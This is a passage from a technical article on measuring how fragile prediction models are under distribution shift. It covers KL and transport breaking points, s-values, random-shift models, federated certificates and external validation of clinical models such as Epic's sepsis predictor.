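Transport distances also depend on units. An analyst has to decide how many years of age equal one unit of blood pressure, and taking the logarithm of a variable changes the distance. Spini prefers KL divergence because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible transformation of the variables.

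The calculation can also be hard, because finding the worst nearby record for a neural network means searching a complicated surface. Some certificates avoid the search by using a bound on how fast the network's output can change, but that bound is also hard to compute and often loose. Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with two of this kind on artificial data. Both of the others became looser as the networks grew more complex, and one quickly became useless as the shift increased. The network's size hardly affected the Hellinger certificate, because it uses only the mean and variance of the loss.

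Rare events can become much worse even when the new distribution is close to the original in KL or Wasserstein distance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves this by adding a few extreme cases to a well-behaved distribution. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that one in a million exceeds 13.8. Mixing in two much larger losses per million can raise the one-in-a-million level to at least 18.8, while the KL distance stays below 0.00002 and the Wasserstein distance below 0.00004. An analyst who cares about the worst of a million uses therefore can't rely on a small limit on either distance, even if the average loss barely changes.

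### Stating the loss instead of the radius

Nobody knows what radius would cover the next hospital. A KL distance of 0.1 means nothing to most doctors, but they may well be able to say that an error rate of 20% is unacceptable. Namkoong and colleagues therefore define a model's stability as the smallest KL distance at which the risk reaches a stated limit y:

I(y) = the minimum of KL(Q, P) over all Q with R(Q) ≥ y.

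They compare this to a 1959 defence of the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues argued that an unrecorded cause, such as a hormone, would need an implausibly strong influence to explain away the link.

Rearranging the KL-ball formula gives the dual:

I(y) = the maximum over λ of (λy − log E_P[e^(λμ)]).

The earlier formula gives the highest risk within a fixed distance, while this one gives the shortest distance at which the risk reaches a fixed level. Both require a search over only one number.

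For a 20% limit, with age and testing allowed to shift, the best λ is about 6.9. The average of e^(6.9μ) over the hospital's patients is about 3.00, so the distance is 6.9 × 0.2 − log 3.00 = 1.38 − 1.10 = 0.28.

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) puts the same distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is exp(−KL) at the breaking point, so a value near 1 means a very small shift is enough to reach it. In the example, the s-value is exp(−0.28), or about 0.75.

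The s-value is designed for any statistical estimate whose sign matters. Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets famous for having the same regression line but very different scatter plots, illustrates how it works. All four have a slope of 0.5 with a p-value of 0.002, but the s-values for the slope are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. Reweighting the data could therefore reduce the slope to zero in the first two datasets but not in the other two.

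Li and colleagues use another measure of the breaking point, the smallest acceptable share, which is 46% in the example. The two measures reach the 20% limit with different mixes of patients.

| Group | Evaluation hospital | KL breaking point | Worst subpopulation at 46% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, untested | 48% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Young, tested | 12% | 11.3% | 26.1% |
| Old, untested | 20% | 13.3% | 30.4% |
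| Old, tested | 20% | 52.8% | 43.5% |

The KL breaking point keeps some patients from every group but makes old, tested patients 2.6 times as common. The subpopulation can make them at most 1/0.46 = 2.2 times as common, and compensates by removing young, untested patients.

The s-value and the smallest acceptable share are different numbers, though they look similar. A subpopulation of share a has density ratios of at most 1/a, so its KL distance is at most log(1/a). Therefore, if the s-value is 0.75, every subpopulation with a share above 75% is under the limit. Calculating the smallest acceptable share directly gives a stronger guarantee, because it lowers that threshold to 46%.

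As with a worst-case risk, the breaking point depends on what may shift.

| What may shift | Smallest acceptable share | KL distance to 20% | s-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything | 61% | 0.024 | 0.98 |
| Age and testing | 46% | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Only testing given age | 24% | 0.83 | 0.43 |

For modest shifts, the KL distance is roughly half the square of the gap between the limit and the average risk, with the gap measured in standard deviations of μ. If anything may shift, μ is the loss, which varies widely from patient to patient. If only age and testing may shift, μ varies less, so the breaking point is farther away. The rule gives 0.34 for the second row, which is somewhat too high because the shift isn't small.

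The s-value can also help decide what to find out about a new hospital. If only the age mix could change, the model would reach 20% only when every patient was old, which gives an s-value of 0.40. If only the share of tested patients could change, the s-value would be 0.67, so the testing rate is more useful to ask about.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler then reweight the evaluation data to match the share of patients tested at the new hospital, using the closest matching distribution in KL distance. If the new hospital tests half its patients, the estimated risk is 15.4%. This method needs one summary figure from the new hospital instead of individual records, but it assumes that tested patients there have the same age mix and error rates as tested patients in the evaluation data.

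### How well the data can locate the breaking point

Namkoong and colleagues proved that estimating the KL distance becomes harder once the limit passes a certain level. The dual formula averages e^(λμ), and a higher limit requires a larger λ. A few cases with very high μ can then dominate the average.

When costs have tails like those of an exponential distribution with mean 1, the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2) for a limit below about 2, but only at about n^(−1/y) for a higher limit y. With 100 times as much data, the error falls by a factor of 10 for a limit just below 2, but only about 3 for a limit of 4. Namkoong and colleagues showed that no other estimator can do substantially better across distributions of this type.

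Error rates avoid this problem because they can't exceed 100%, which limits how much any single case can affect the result. Analysts who measure losses in money or waiting time do have to worry about it. The same problem means that choosing an acceptable loss still takes judgement, since the data may provide little evidence about a very high limit.

For error rates, the larger problem is usually the estimate of μ. Namkoong and colleagues' estimate of the KL distance is a plug-in estimate, like the estimate of the smallest acceptable share. The table shows the result for a 20% limit if the fitted model again pulls every group's error rate halfway towards 12.2%.

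| | True μ | Fitted μ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest acceptable share | 46% | 23% |
| KL distance | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| s-value | 0.75 | 0.32 |

The fitted μ puts the breaking point four times as far away in KL distance. The highest fitted value is only 21.1%, so the model seems to reach 20% only if nearly all the patients are old and tested. An analyst would see no sign of trouble in the result. Spini constructs a debiased estimator of the KL distance for policy effects. Reviewers of predictive models would need a similar estimator before they could treat a large distance as reassuring.

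### Putting a price on both kinds of change

A new hospital may have both a different mix of patients and slightly different measurements. Blanchet and colleagues account for both by giving each evaluation case a record and a weight, either of which can change in a shift. They assign a penalty θ₁ to altering records and a penalty θ₂ to changing weights, then find the combination of changes with the smallest total penalty that raises the risk to the stated limit.

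With θ₁ set to infinity, nobody can alter a record, and the measure becomes the KL distance multiplied by θ₂. With θ₂ set to infinity, only alterations remain. For finite prices and the KL version of the weighting cost, the breaking point is

the maximum over h ≥ 0 of h × y − θ₂ × log E_P[e^(g/θ₂)],

where g is the highest value of h × loss minus the cost of alteration that any change to the case can achieve. For a yes-or-no error, g has a simple form. It is h for a case that the model already gets wrong. For any other case, it is h minus θ₁ times the squared distance to the nearest record that the model would get wrong, or zero if that is negative.

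On artificial data with two groups of points, reweighting alone put most of the weight on a few points near the boundary between the model's predictions. Alteration alone moved many points a long way. Allowing both produced more moderate changes, which Blanchet and colleagues consider more realistic. However, the analyst must then choose how heavily to count altering a record relative to making it more common, and has no more basis for that choice than for choosing a radius.

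The exchange rate between altering records and reweighting them can change which model looks better. Blanchet and colleagues compared small neural networks that predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000 a year. A network trained on deliberately altered records was more stable when alterations added little to the distance, while one trained to emphasise cases with high losses was more stable when reweighting added little. Both were more stable than a network trained in the ordinary way.

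They also looked for the features that made the income models fragile by computing how much each feature alone had to be altered to raise the error rate to 40%. An indicator for being American Indian was among the five most sensitive features in both a neural network and a simpler logistic regression. The network was about 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group it served worst. Retraining it on records with only the American Indian indicator altered helped the worst-served group more than altering all the racial indicators did.

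This is useful for finding out what a model relies on, but less useful as a distance to a real setting, because no new region would change people's recorded race while leaving their income and everything else the same.

### How far is 0.28?

Critics can object that measuring the distance to failure only moves the difficulty, because the analyst has to interpret a radius after the calculation instead of choosing one before it. The example model is safe from this kind of shift if hospitals typically differ by a KL distance of 0.05, but it may not be if they differ by 1.

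Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating any s-value above 0.6 as a warning, which would flag the example model. They base that threshold on their own experience and say the right one depends on how much the analyst expects settings to differ. They expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking, which doesn't require knowing the size of the next shift, as long as the analyst computes every distance in the same way on the same data.

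The survey of health care use from the opening section provides a test. Namkoong and colleagues trained three models on data from 2015 to predict whether people on low incomes had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They allowed a few core variables to shift, including health, employment and home visits by professionals, and set the limit at an error rate of 44%.

| Model | Error on 2015 data | KL distance to 44% error | Performance in later years |
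| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 | Fell substantially |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | Stable |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | Stable |

The measure correctly identified the boosted trees as the worst model, even though they had the best average error in 2015. They relied heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a lot in later years, and they remained the least stable model for limits from 28% to 50%. But the sizes of the gaps between models were misleading. The random forest's distance was much closer to that of the boosted trees than to that of logistic regression, yet it later performed about as well as logistic regression. With only three models and one survey, the measure could have identified the worst model by luck.

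Rankings can also reverse when the limit changes. Suppose a second model in the hospital example has an error rate of 14% for young patients and 17% for old ones, whether or not they were tested. With a limit of 15.5%, its KL distance is 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the original model, so it looks less stable. With a limit of 20%, it never fails, because no mix of patients can push its error rate above 17%. Namkoong and colleagues recommend plotting the distance over a range of limits, which would reveal such reversals.

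Measuring some real shifts is a more direct reply to the objection. Spini suggests comparing the breaking point with known differences between places, and applies the method to an experiment in Oregon that offered health insurance to people on low incomes. The participants were older, less healthy and more often White than the national population. Census data include some of these characteristics for other states, so an analyst can check whether the differences between states are large enough to overturn a finding.

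In the running example, the two other hospitals are at KL distances of 0.08 and 0.14, both well short of 0.28. A reviewer who considered them typical would have some reason for confidence. But the comparison has to use the same variables on both sides. KL distances add across independent variables, so two hospitals that differ slightly in 20 irrelevant ways can be far apart without any effect on the model's risk. One solution is to compare only the distributions of μ, which ignores any difference that doesn't affect the expected loss.

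The distance also doesn't show the direction of the shift. A hospital with only young, untested patients is at a KL distance of 0.73, far beyond the breaking point, but the model's error rate there is 5%. If the groups keep their error rates, the model is guaranteed to stay under the limit at every hospital closer than the breaking point, but it may also stay under the limit at hospitals farther away.

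Recorded variables can't provide a benchmark for changes in unrecorded ones. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) partly addresses this problem for treatment effects. It splits the error from an unrecorded variable into how strongly the variable changes the effect and how much it differs between the trial and the new population. The analyst then calculates how large these would have to be to reverse a conclusion, and compares them with the same quantities for recorded variables. If an unrecorded variable would have to matter three times as much as age to reverse the conclusion, such a variable may be implausible, but the data can't rule it out.

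The most misleading distances come from narrow datasets. Suppose the example hospital had no old, tested patients. The average error rate would be 7.8% and the highest group rate 15%, so no reweighting of the groups could raise the average to 20%. The KL distance would be infinite and the s-value zero, and the model would look perfectly stable because the data left out the patients it diagnoses worst. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) describes the same paradox in experiments, where more varied samples tend to make a finding look less robust. A hospital that compares two models should therefore test both on the same patients, and a developer shouldn't get credit for a large distance measured on an unusually uniform group.

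## The case for treating new settings as random draws

Hospitals differ for ordinary reasons, such as local referral habits, staff turnover and how people record symptoms, so a model's task is harder in some places and easier in others. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, argue that such differences are not "adversarial in nature" and model them as random. The analyst can then report a range for the model's performance in a new setting, with a probability attached, instead of a worst case.

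### A range for the next hospital

The example hospital's estimate of 12.2% has a standard error of 1.03 percentage points, which gives the 95% sampling interval of plus or minus 2.0 points. Suppose that true error rates also vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the evaluation hospital is at the centre of that variation. The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add:

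√(1.03² + 3²) = 3.17 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 6.2 points, so the 95% range for a new hospital is about 6.0% to 18.4%. This range includes the figures for the two other hospitals in the example, 14.8% and 15.8%. Testing 100,000 patients instead of 1,000 would narrow the range only slightly, to 6.3% to 18.1%.

If the variation is roughly normal, the new hospital has a 19% chance of an error rate above 15% and less than a 1% chance of one above 20%.

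This range is too narrow if the evaluation hospital isn't at the centre, and its own error rate may be unusually high or low. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, derive the variance of the difference between two settings that both depart at random from a common parent population. It is the sum of the two settings' variances minus twice their covariance. For two unrelated hospitals, the between-setting variance therefore counts twice, and the range widens to between 3.6% and 20.8%. The range is narrower for hospitals that tend to depart from the average in the same direction.

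### Many small shifts at once

Jeong and Rothenhäusler derive the between-setting variance from a model of how settings come to differ. They divide all possible combinations of inputs and outcomes into m cells that are equally probable under the original distribution. They give each cell a density ratio w, drawn independently from a distribution of positive numbers with mean 1, and then rescale the ratios so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the resulting setting, some kinds of case are a little more common than before and others a little less.

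The cells divide inputs and outcomes together, so both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. When there are many cells and each matters little, a central limit theorem applies. The error in using one setting's average loss to estimate another's is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a variance of

(1/n + τ²) × Var(ℓ), where τ² = Var(w)/m.

The 1/n term is sampling error, and the τ² term is variation between settings. In the example, the variance of the loss is 0.122 × 0.878 = 0.107, so a standard deviation of 3 points between hospitals means τ² = 0.03²/0.107 = 0.0084. Thirty cells whose density ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 would produce about that much variation.

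Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, express this as an effective sample size, 1/(1/n + τ²). The hospital's 1,000 patients provide as much information about a new hospital as 106 patients sampled there would. Even an unlimited number of patients from the first hospital would provide only as much as 119.

The strongest implication of the random-draw model is that the same τ² applies to the average of any variable, whether a patient's age, a test result or the predictive model's loss. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) gives a version of the theorem for groups, in which the variance of a group's error rate is τ² times the variance of the loss within the group, divided by the group's share of patients. The table applies these results to the example.

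| Quantity | Evaluation hospital | Standard deviation between hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate, all patients | 12.2% | 3.0 points |
| Share of patients who are old | 40% | 4.5 points |
| Share of patients tested | 32% | 4.3 points |
| Error rate, young and untested | 5% | 2.9 points |
| Error rate, old and tested | 30% | 9.4 points |

Covariate shift would hold the last two rows fixed. Here they vary too, and the error rates of small groups vary most.

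Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that a single factor for all variables follows from a symmetry assumption, roughly that the shift favours no direction over any other. Their best example is replication studies, in which several teams follow the same protocol and differ only through many unintended deviations from it. The assumption fits a new blood analyser poorly, since the analyser could change the model's error rate a lot without affecting the age mix.

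### What one dataset leaves out

The hospital can estimate everything in the formula except τ². Its patients all passed through the same laboratory and admissions desk, so whatever sets this hospital apart affected the whole sample. The usual variance estimate measures how much patients differ from one another, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that it converges to Var(ℓ) however large τ² is. Estimating τ² therefore requires other data or an extra assumption.

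The most direct evidence comes from several past settings. Suppose five hospitals each test the model on 1,000 patients, and their error rates average 12.2% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the rates are normally distributed, the 95% range for the rate measured on 1,000 patients at a sixth hospital is 2.5% to 21.9%. The range is this wide because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

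A range based on ranks doesn't require results to be normally distributed. If K past results and the next one are all independent draws from the same distribution, the next is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so it falls between the lowest and highest past results with probability (K − 1)/(K + 1). That probability is zero with one hospital and 67% with five, and reaching 95% takes 39.

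Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, extend this reasoning to models fitted on some settings and tested on others. They predicted the guaranteed sum that people would value as much as a given lottery, treating each group of experimental subjects as a setting. Flexible machine learning methods were slightly more accurate than standard economic models within most groups, but the economic models did better across groups. The researchers divided each model's error on a new group by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to that group. The 81% range for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model, and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest. Andrews and colleagues call the assumption of independent draws restrictive and also give a procedure for a new setting drawn from a different distribution.

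Past periods can be used in the same way as past hospitals. In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) apply the random shift model to what remains after an analyst removes trends and seasonal patterns. They let the density ratios in one period depend on those in earlier periods, so recent data can be more informative than old data. They use this shift model to decide how much to weight each past period in training. An analyst can also use past periods to estimate how much a fixed model's error rate tends to change from year to year. Jeong, Johari and colleagues acknowledge that treating the cells as independent is "a strong assumption".

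### Learning the shift from known population figures

If the same τ² applies to every variable, the analyst can estimate it without any outcomes from the new setting. Jin and Rothenhäusler compare the averages of many recorded variables in the two settings. Each squared difference between the averages, divided by the variable's variance, should be about 1/n + 1/n′ + τ² on average, where n′ is the number of cases from the new setting.

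Suppose a new hospital publishes averages for five unrelated characteristics of a very large number of patients, and they differ from the evaluation hospital's by 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. The average squared gap is 0.0096. Subtracting 1/1,000 for sampling error leaves a τ² of 0.0086, which implies a standard deviation of 3.0 points in the model's error rate. With only five gaps, a 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 1.7 to 7.8 points, so the method needs many characteristics that are not closely related. In an analysis of incomes across American states, Jeong and Rothenhäusler used the shares of workers in about 500 occupations.

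An evaluator can also estimate τ² from published subgroup summaries. In *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) consider a shop chain that has full sales records from one store but only totals and averages from the others. They use these summaries to update a forecasting model, and the estimated τ² determines how much they change it. An evaluator could instead use the same estimate to set a range for a fixed model's performance.

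The weak point is using shifts in the recorded variables to infer how much the loss will shift. If the next hospital has similar patients but a different laboratory, the published averages will match well, the estimate of τ² will be small, and the range will be too narrow. Jin and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that outcomes may shift more than inputs do, and suggest checking how the results change with a larger τ² for the outcome.

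### Estimates that should agree

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's original 2022 proposal needs only one dataset. The analyst finds several ways to estimate the same quantity that would all agree given unlimited data from the target population. In economics, the analyst might estimate one effect using different sets of control variables. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, the analyst attributes the excess to random shift.

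For the example hospital, suppose the model should make errors equally often in every season. With 250 patients in each quarter of the year, sampling error alone would give the four quarterly error rates a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With τ² = 0.0084, it would be 6.3 points. If the hospital did observe 6.3 points, the 95% interval for the error rate in the target population would be

12.2% ± 3.18 × 6.3/√4,

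or about 2% to 22%. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because there are only four estimates.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler say that the analyst must justify the agreement assumption with background knowledge. If the model really does worse in winter, the interval will be too wide. An interval that is too narrow is more dangerous, and it could result from an unusual laboratory that raised the error rate equally in all four quarters, since comparing the quarters would not reveal the increase. The random shift model rules this out by assuming that every cell shifts independently, so the method's estimate of between-setting variance depends on that assumption as much as on the data. Jeong and Rothenhäusler advise choosing estimates that are vulnerable to different biases, which is harder for a fixed model's error rate than for an economic effect.

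### Random and systematic shifts together

The hospital with older patients doesn't look like a random draw. According to the table, the share of old patients should vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so a share of 60% is more than four standard deviations from the original 40%. A hospital like this probably specialises in older patients.

Jin and Rothenhäusler's hybrid model, published in November 2026, allows for both kinds of difference. The new setting arises in two steps. A systematic step changes the distribution of some recorded variables, and then a random step perturbs every cell. The density ratio is the product of the two:

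w = (fixed ratio for the systematic variables) × (random ratio for the cell).

Reweighting corrects for the systematic part, because the analyst can learn its direction from the data, and the variance accounts for the random part. In the example, reweighting by age moves the centre of the range from 12.2% to 14.8%. With the same τ², the range for the hospital with older patients is about 8% to 22%.

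Treating every difference as systematic makes the estimate noisier, because the fitted weights adjust for chance differences between the hospitals. It also produces an interval that leaves out the random changes in P(Y|X). To decide which variables have shifted systematically, Jin and Rothenhäusler look for differences too large for the random part to explain. They acknowledge that they have no complete theory for intervals computed after this search.

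The method estimates an average outcome in the new setting, such as a model's loss. On data from three collections of sites, it was more accurate than standard reweighting, but for several American states its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

### Certificates for unseen clients

Federated learning trains one model on the data of many clients, such as phones or hospitals, without gathering the data in one place. Treating new settings as random draws works well here because the developer can collect the model's average loss from every client. In *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2025) treat each client's data distribution as a draw from a meta-distribution, which is a distribution over distributions. They bound the share of unseen clients for whom the model's risk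 exceeds a limit.

Take K clients with n cases each, and suppose the loss is between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − ε, for every limit y at once, the share of clients with a risk of at least y is no more than

(the share of tested clients with an average loss of at least y − √(log((K + 1)/ε)/2n)) + √(log(2(K + 1)/ε)/2K).

The adjustment to y accounts for sampling error within each client, and the last term accounts for having seen only K clients. With 500 clients, 1,000 cases each and 95% confidence, these are 6.8 and 10.0 percentage points. If 3% of the tested clients had measured error rates of at least 13.2%, then at most 13% of all clients have true error rates of 20% or more. The last term is 20 points for 100 clients and 55 for ten. For one client it exceeds 100 points, which makes the bound uninformative.

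The next network may also differ from the tested one, as when a developer tests an app in Hong Kong and releases it in New York. Najafi and colleagues handle this by taking the worst case over meta-distributions. In one version, the shift changes how common each type of client is. The server reweights the clients to make the result as bad as possible, within a limit on the KL distance or a similar measure. If 10% of clients exceed the acceptable risk, a KL limit of 0.1 allows that share to rise to about 26%, before adding margins for sampling error.

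Another version uses optimal-transport distance, which allows for new types of client. Each client reports the model's worst loss under shifts of various sizes in its own data. The server then divides a total shift allowance among the clients to maximise the average of these losses. The theorem for this version bounds the average risk across clients, but not the share of clients whose risk exceeds a limit. Clients do not hand over their data in either version.

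Najafi and colleagues tested the certificates on image classifiers, using 1,000 simulated clients with 1,000 images each. They made the clients differ by randomly distorting the images or changing the mix of classes. Bounds computed from 500 clients held for the whole population. This confirms that the bounds work when clients are random draws, as the simulated clients were by design. Volunteers in a real trial, however, could differ systematically from later users.

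### Predicting a clinical model's performance

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution for the model's performance in the new population. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, build this distribution from the results of earlier studies, including the disease's prevalence, the model's AUC and how well its predicted risks match observed rates. They repeatedly draw a possible true performance from the distribution, simulate a validation study of a given size, and record its results. Together, these results form a predictive distribution for a future study.

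This approach is mainly useful for planning studies. An investigator can find the sample size that gives a 90% chance of estimating the AUC precisely enough, without assuming its true value is known. The investigator can also estimate how much a study would improve the decision about whether to use the model. For a model that predicts which hospitalized COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, the study needed to inform that decision was considerably smaller than the one needed to estimate calibration precisely.

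The same calculation works for the example. Suppose existing practice has an error rate of 15%, and the new hospital must decide whether to switch to the model. The model's expected error rate is 12.2%, so the hospital should switch. But the model has a 19% chance of doing worse than existing practice. Learning the model's true error rate beforehand would prevent an average of about 3 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, which the hospital can weigh against the cost of a study.

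These answers depend on the starting distribution. If that distribution reflects only the sampling error of one earlier study, it will be close to the interval from 10.2% to 14.2%, and the chance that the model does worse than existing practice will appear to be 0.3%. The Bayesian calculation therefore needs the between-setting variance, as the others do.

### A range or a bound

A worst-case bound can be much higher than a typical result at the same distance. Random density ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5 put a new hospital at a KL distance of about 0.12 from the first. If any shift is allowed, the worst hospital at that distance has an error rate of about 31%. With 30 cells, a random hospital at the same distance has only about a 2.5% chance of exceeding 18%. The worst-case shift makes every kind of misdiagnosed patient more common, while a random shift makes some kinds more common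 and others less, so most of the changes cancel out. With m cells and small shifts, the worst-case change in risk is about √m times the typical one.

But the range isn't narrower because it requires less knowledge. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, compare the two approaches for a single dataset. For the mean of a normal variable with a variance of 1, the margin that covers every distribution within a KL distance ρ is

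1.96/√n + √(2ρ).

Neither the second part nor the between-setting term in the random model ever shrinks. The analyst must find a source for τ² in the random model and for ρ in the other case.

The range is more useful to a single hospital deciding whether to buy the model than to a regulator approving it for 200 hospitals, because it gives the single hospital's chances of a good or bad result. Even if the 95% range is correct, about five of the 200 hospitals should end up above it, and the worst will probably have an error rate of around 20%. The range also describes only a hospital's average, so it doesn't replace the worst-subpopulation test.

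A bound is also safer when the next setting isn't a random draw. The hospitals that buy a model may be poorer or busier than those that tested it, and loan applicants may learn which answers raise their scores. Past variation between settings is a poor guide to such changes, but a bound still holds if the uncertainty set includes them.

When labelled results exist from a few dozen comparable hospitals, the analyst can measure the between-setting variance, and the range is the better guide for the next hospital of the same kind. With only one dataset, the standard deviation of 3 points is an assumption. Raising it to 5 points would widen the example's range to 2.2%–22.2%.

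## The case for collecting data at each new setting

Each method described so far replaces missing knowledge about the next hospital with an assumption, such as a limit on how far the odds can change or a standard deviation between hospitals. Many researchers who test clinical models think hospitals should collect the missing data instead.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to collect data at each new setting: patients differ between places, staff measure and record things differently, and both patients and measurement practices change over time. It therefore recommends a local validation study before a hospital adopts a model, and monitoring afterwards. Reweighting can handle differences between patients if the evaluation dataset records the characteristics that matter, but it can't handle the concept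 shift that new measurements or treatments can cause.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that every hospital that adopts a model should test it and keep retesting it. In their view, researchers often pick external datasets because they are available, even if they don't resemble the hospitals that will use the model. They are most sceptical that a model will work equally well across hospitals when its inputs reflect how a hospital operates as well as its patients' biology. For example, they would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

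One proposal is for a hospital to start with its own historical records, then run the model in silent mode, where it makes predictions for current patients that staff don't see. The hospital compares these predictions with what happened and fine-tunes the model on the new data. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so the hospital needs more patients to test that version.

### How much performance varies between hospitals

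Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death among hospitalized COVID-19 patients, which researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its AUC averaged 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval for a new cohort of 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration, which is how well predicted risks match observed rates, varied much more. On average there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted, but the interval for a new cohort ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the next hospital could have less than a quarter of the predicted deaths or almost twice as many.

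Some of this variation comes from the mix of patients. In a study of 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the data used to develop the models to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop was of the kind that reweighting can address. The other two thirds may overstate the effect of new settings, because models usually score higher on the data used to develop them than on fresh data from the same hospital.

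*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 external validations of models from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Two of the validations each covered seven or more hospitals in a single network.

| Model | Hospitals | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Epic's own figure |
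| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Patient deterioration | 7 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The deterioration model averaged 0.79 across all its validations, almost exactly what Epic reported, so external results aren't always disappointing. But even this model performed much better at some hospitals than at others.

Chance explains very little of the variation in the sepsis model's AUC between hospitals. Each hospital's 95% interval extends at most 0.02 from its estimate, while the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.07. If AUCs are normally distributed across hospitals, the 95% range for a tenth hospital runs from 0.49, which is no better than guessing, to 0.82, which is good. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar range, 0.47 to 0.83, for earlier external validations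 of this model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of the sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

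In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with each system's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

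| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Correct alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first in all four systems. It also varied less than the first, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same systems. Local fine-tuning may have helped, but the second version is also a different type of model. Because every system fine-tuned the second version, the table compares four related models and doesn't show how one fixed model would vary.

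The thresholds show why a hospital needs its own data even when the AUC is good. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and no one could have learned this from Emory's data.

The differences in AUC are weaker evidence for local testing because they partly reflect the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the second version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. Most of the other patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis, so they were probably easy to rank as low risk. The two systems with the highest AUCs in the table also had many short visits,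 with a median stay of about five hours. An analyst with detailed records from one system could have predicted some of their advantage by reweighting.

### What local data reveal

In the running example, reweighting predicts a 15.8% error rate for the hospital that tests more. Suppose that hospital also uses the different blood assay from the opening section, which raises the error rate for old, tested patients to 45%. Its overall error rate is then 20.6%, which exceeds even the 18.0% bound for the worst 40% of patients when only testing may shift. Allowing the outcome to shift too raises the bound to 30.5%, which gives little idea of what to expect at this hospital.

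Equipment can have a large effect on a model's performance. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in radiographs with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on characteristics such as age and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The network had apparently learned which scanners and orders were associated with fractures, so it could fail at a hospital that uses one scanner for all patients. The researchers found this without new data because their records listed the scanner for each image. But no analysis of those records could show how the network would perform on images from a scanner that was not in the dataset.

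Hospitals can also use the same name for different information. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that a field called "sex" could contain sex at birth in a manufacturer's data and self-reported sex in a hospital's. Reweighting would treat the two as the same variable. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and about a fifth of the variation in recorded hormone use came from which clinician had examined the patient.

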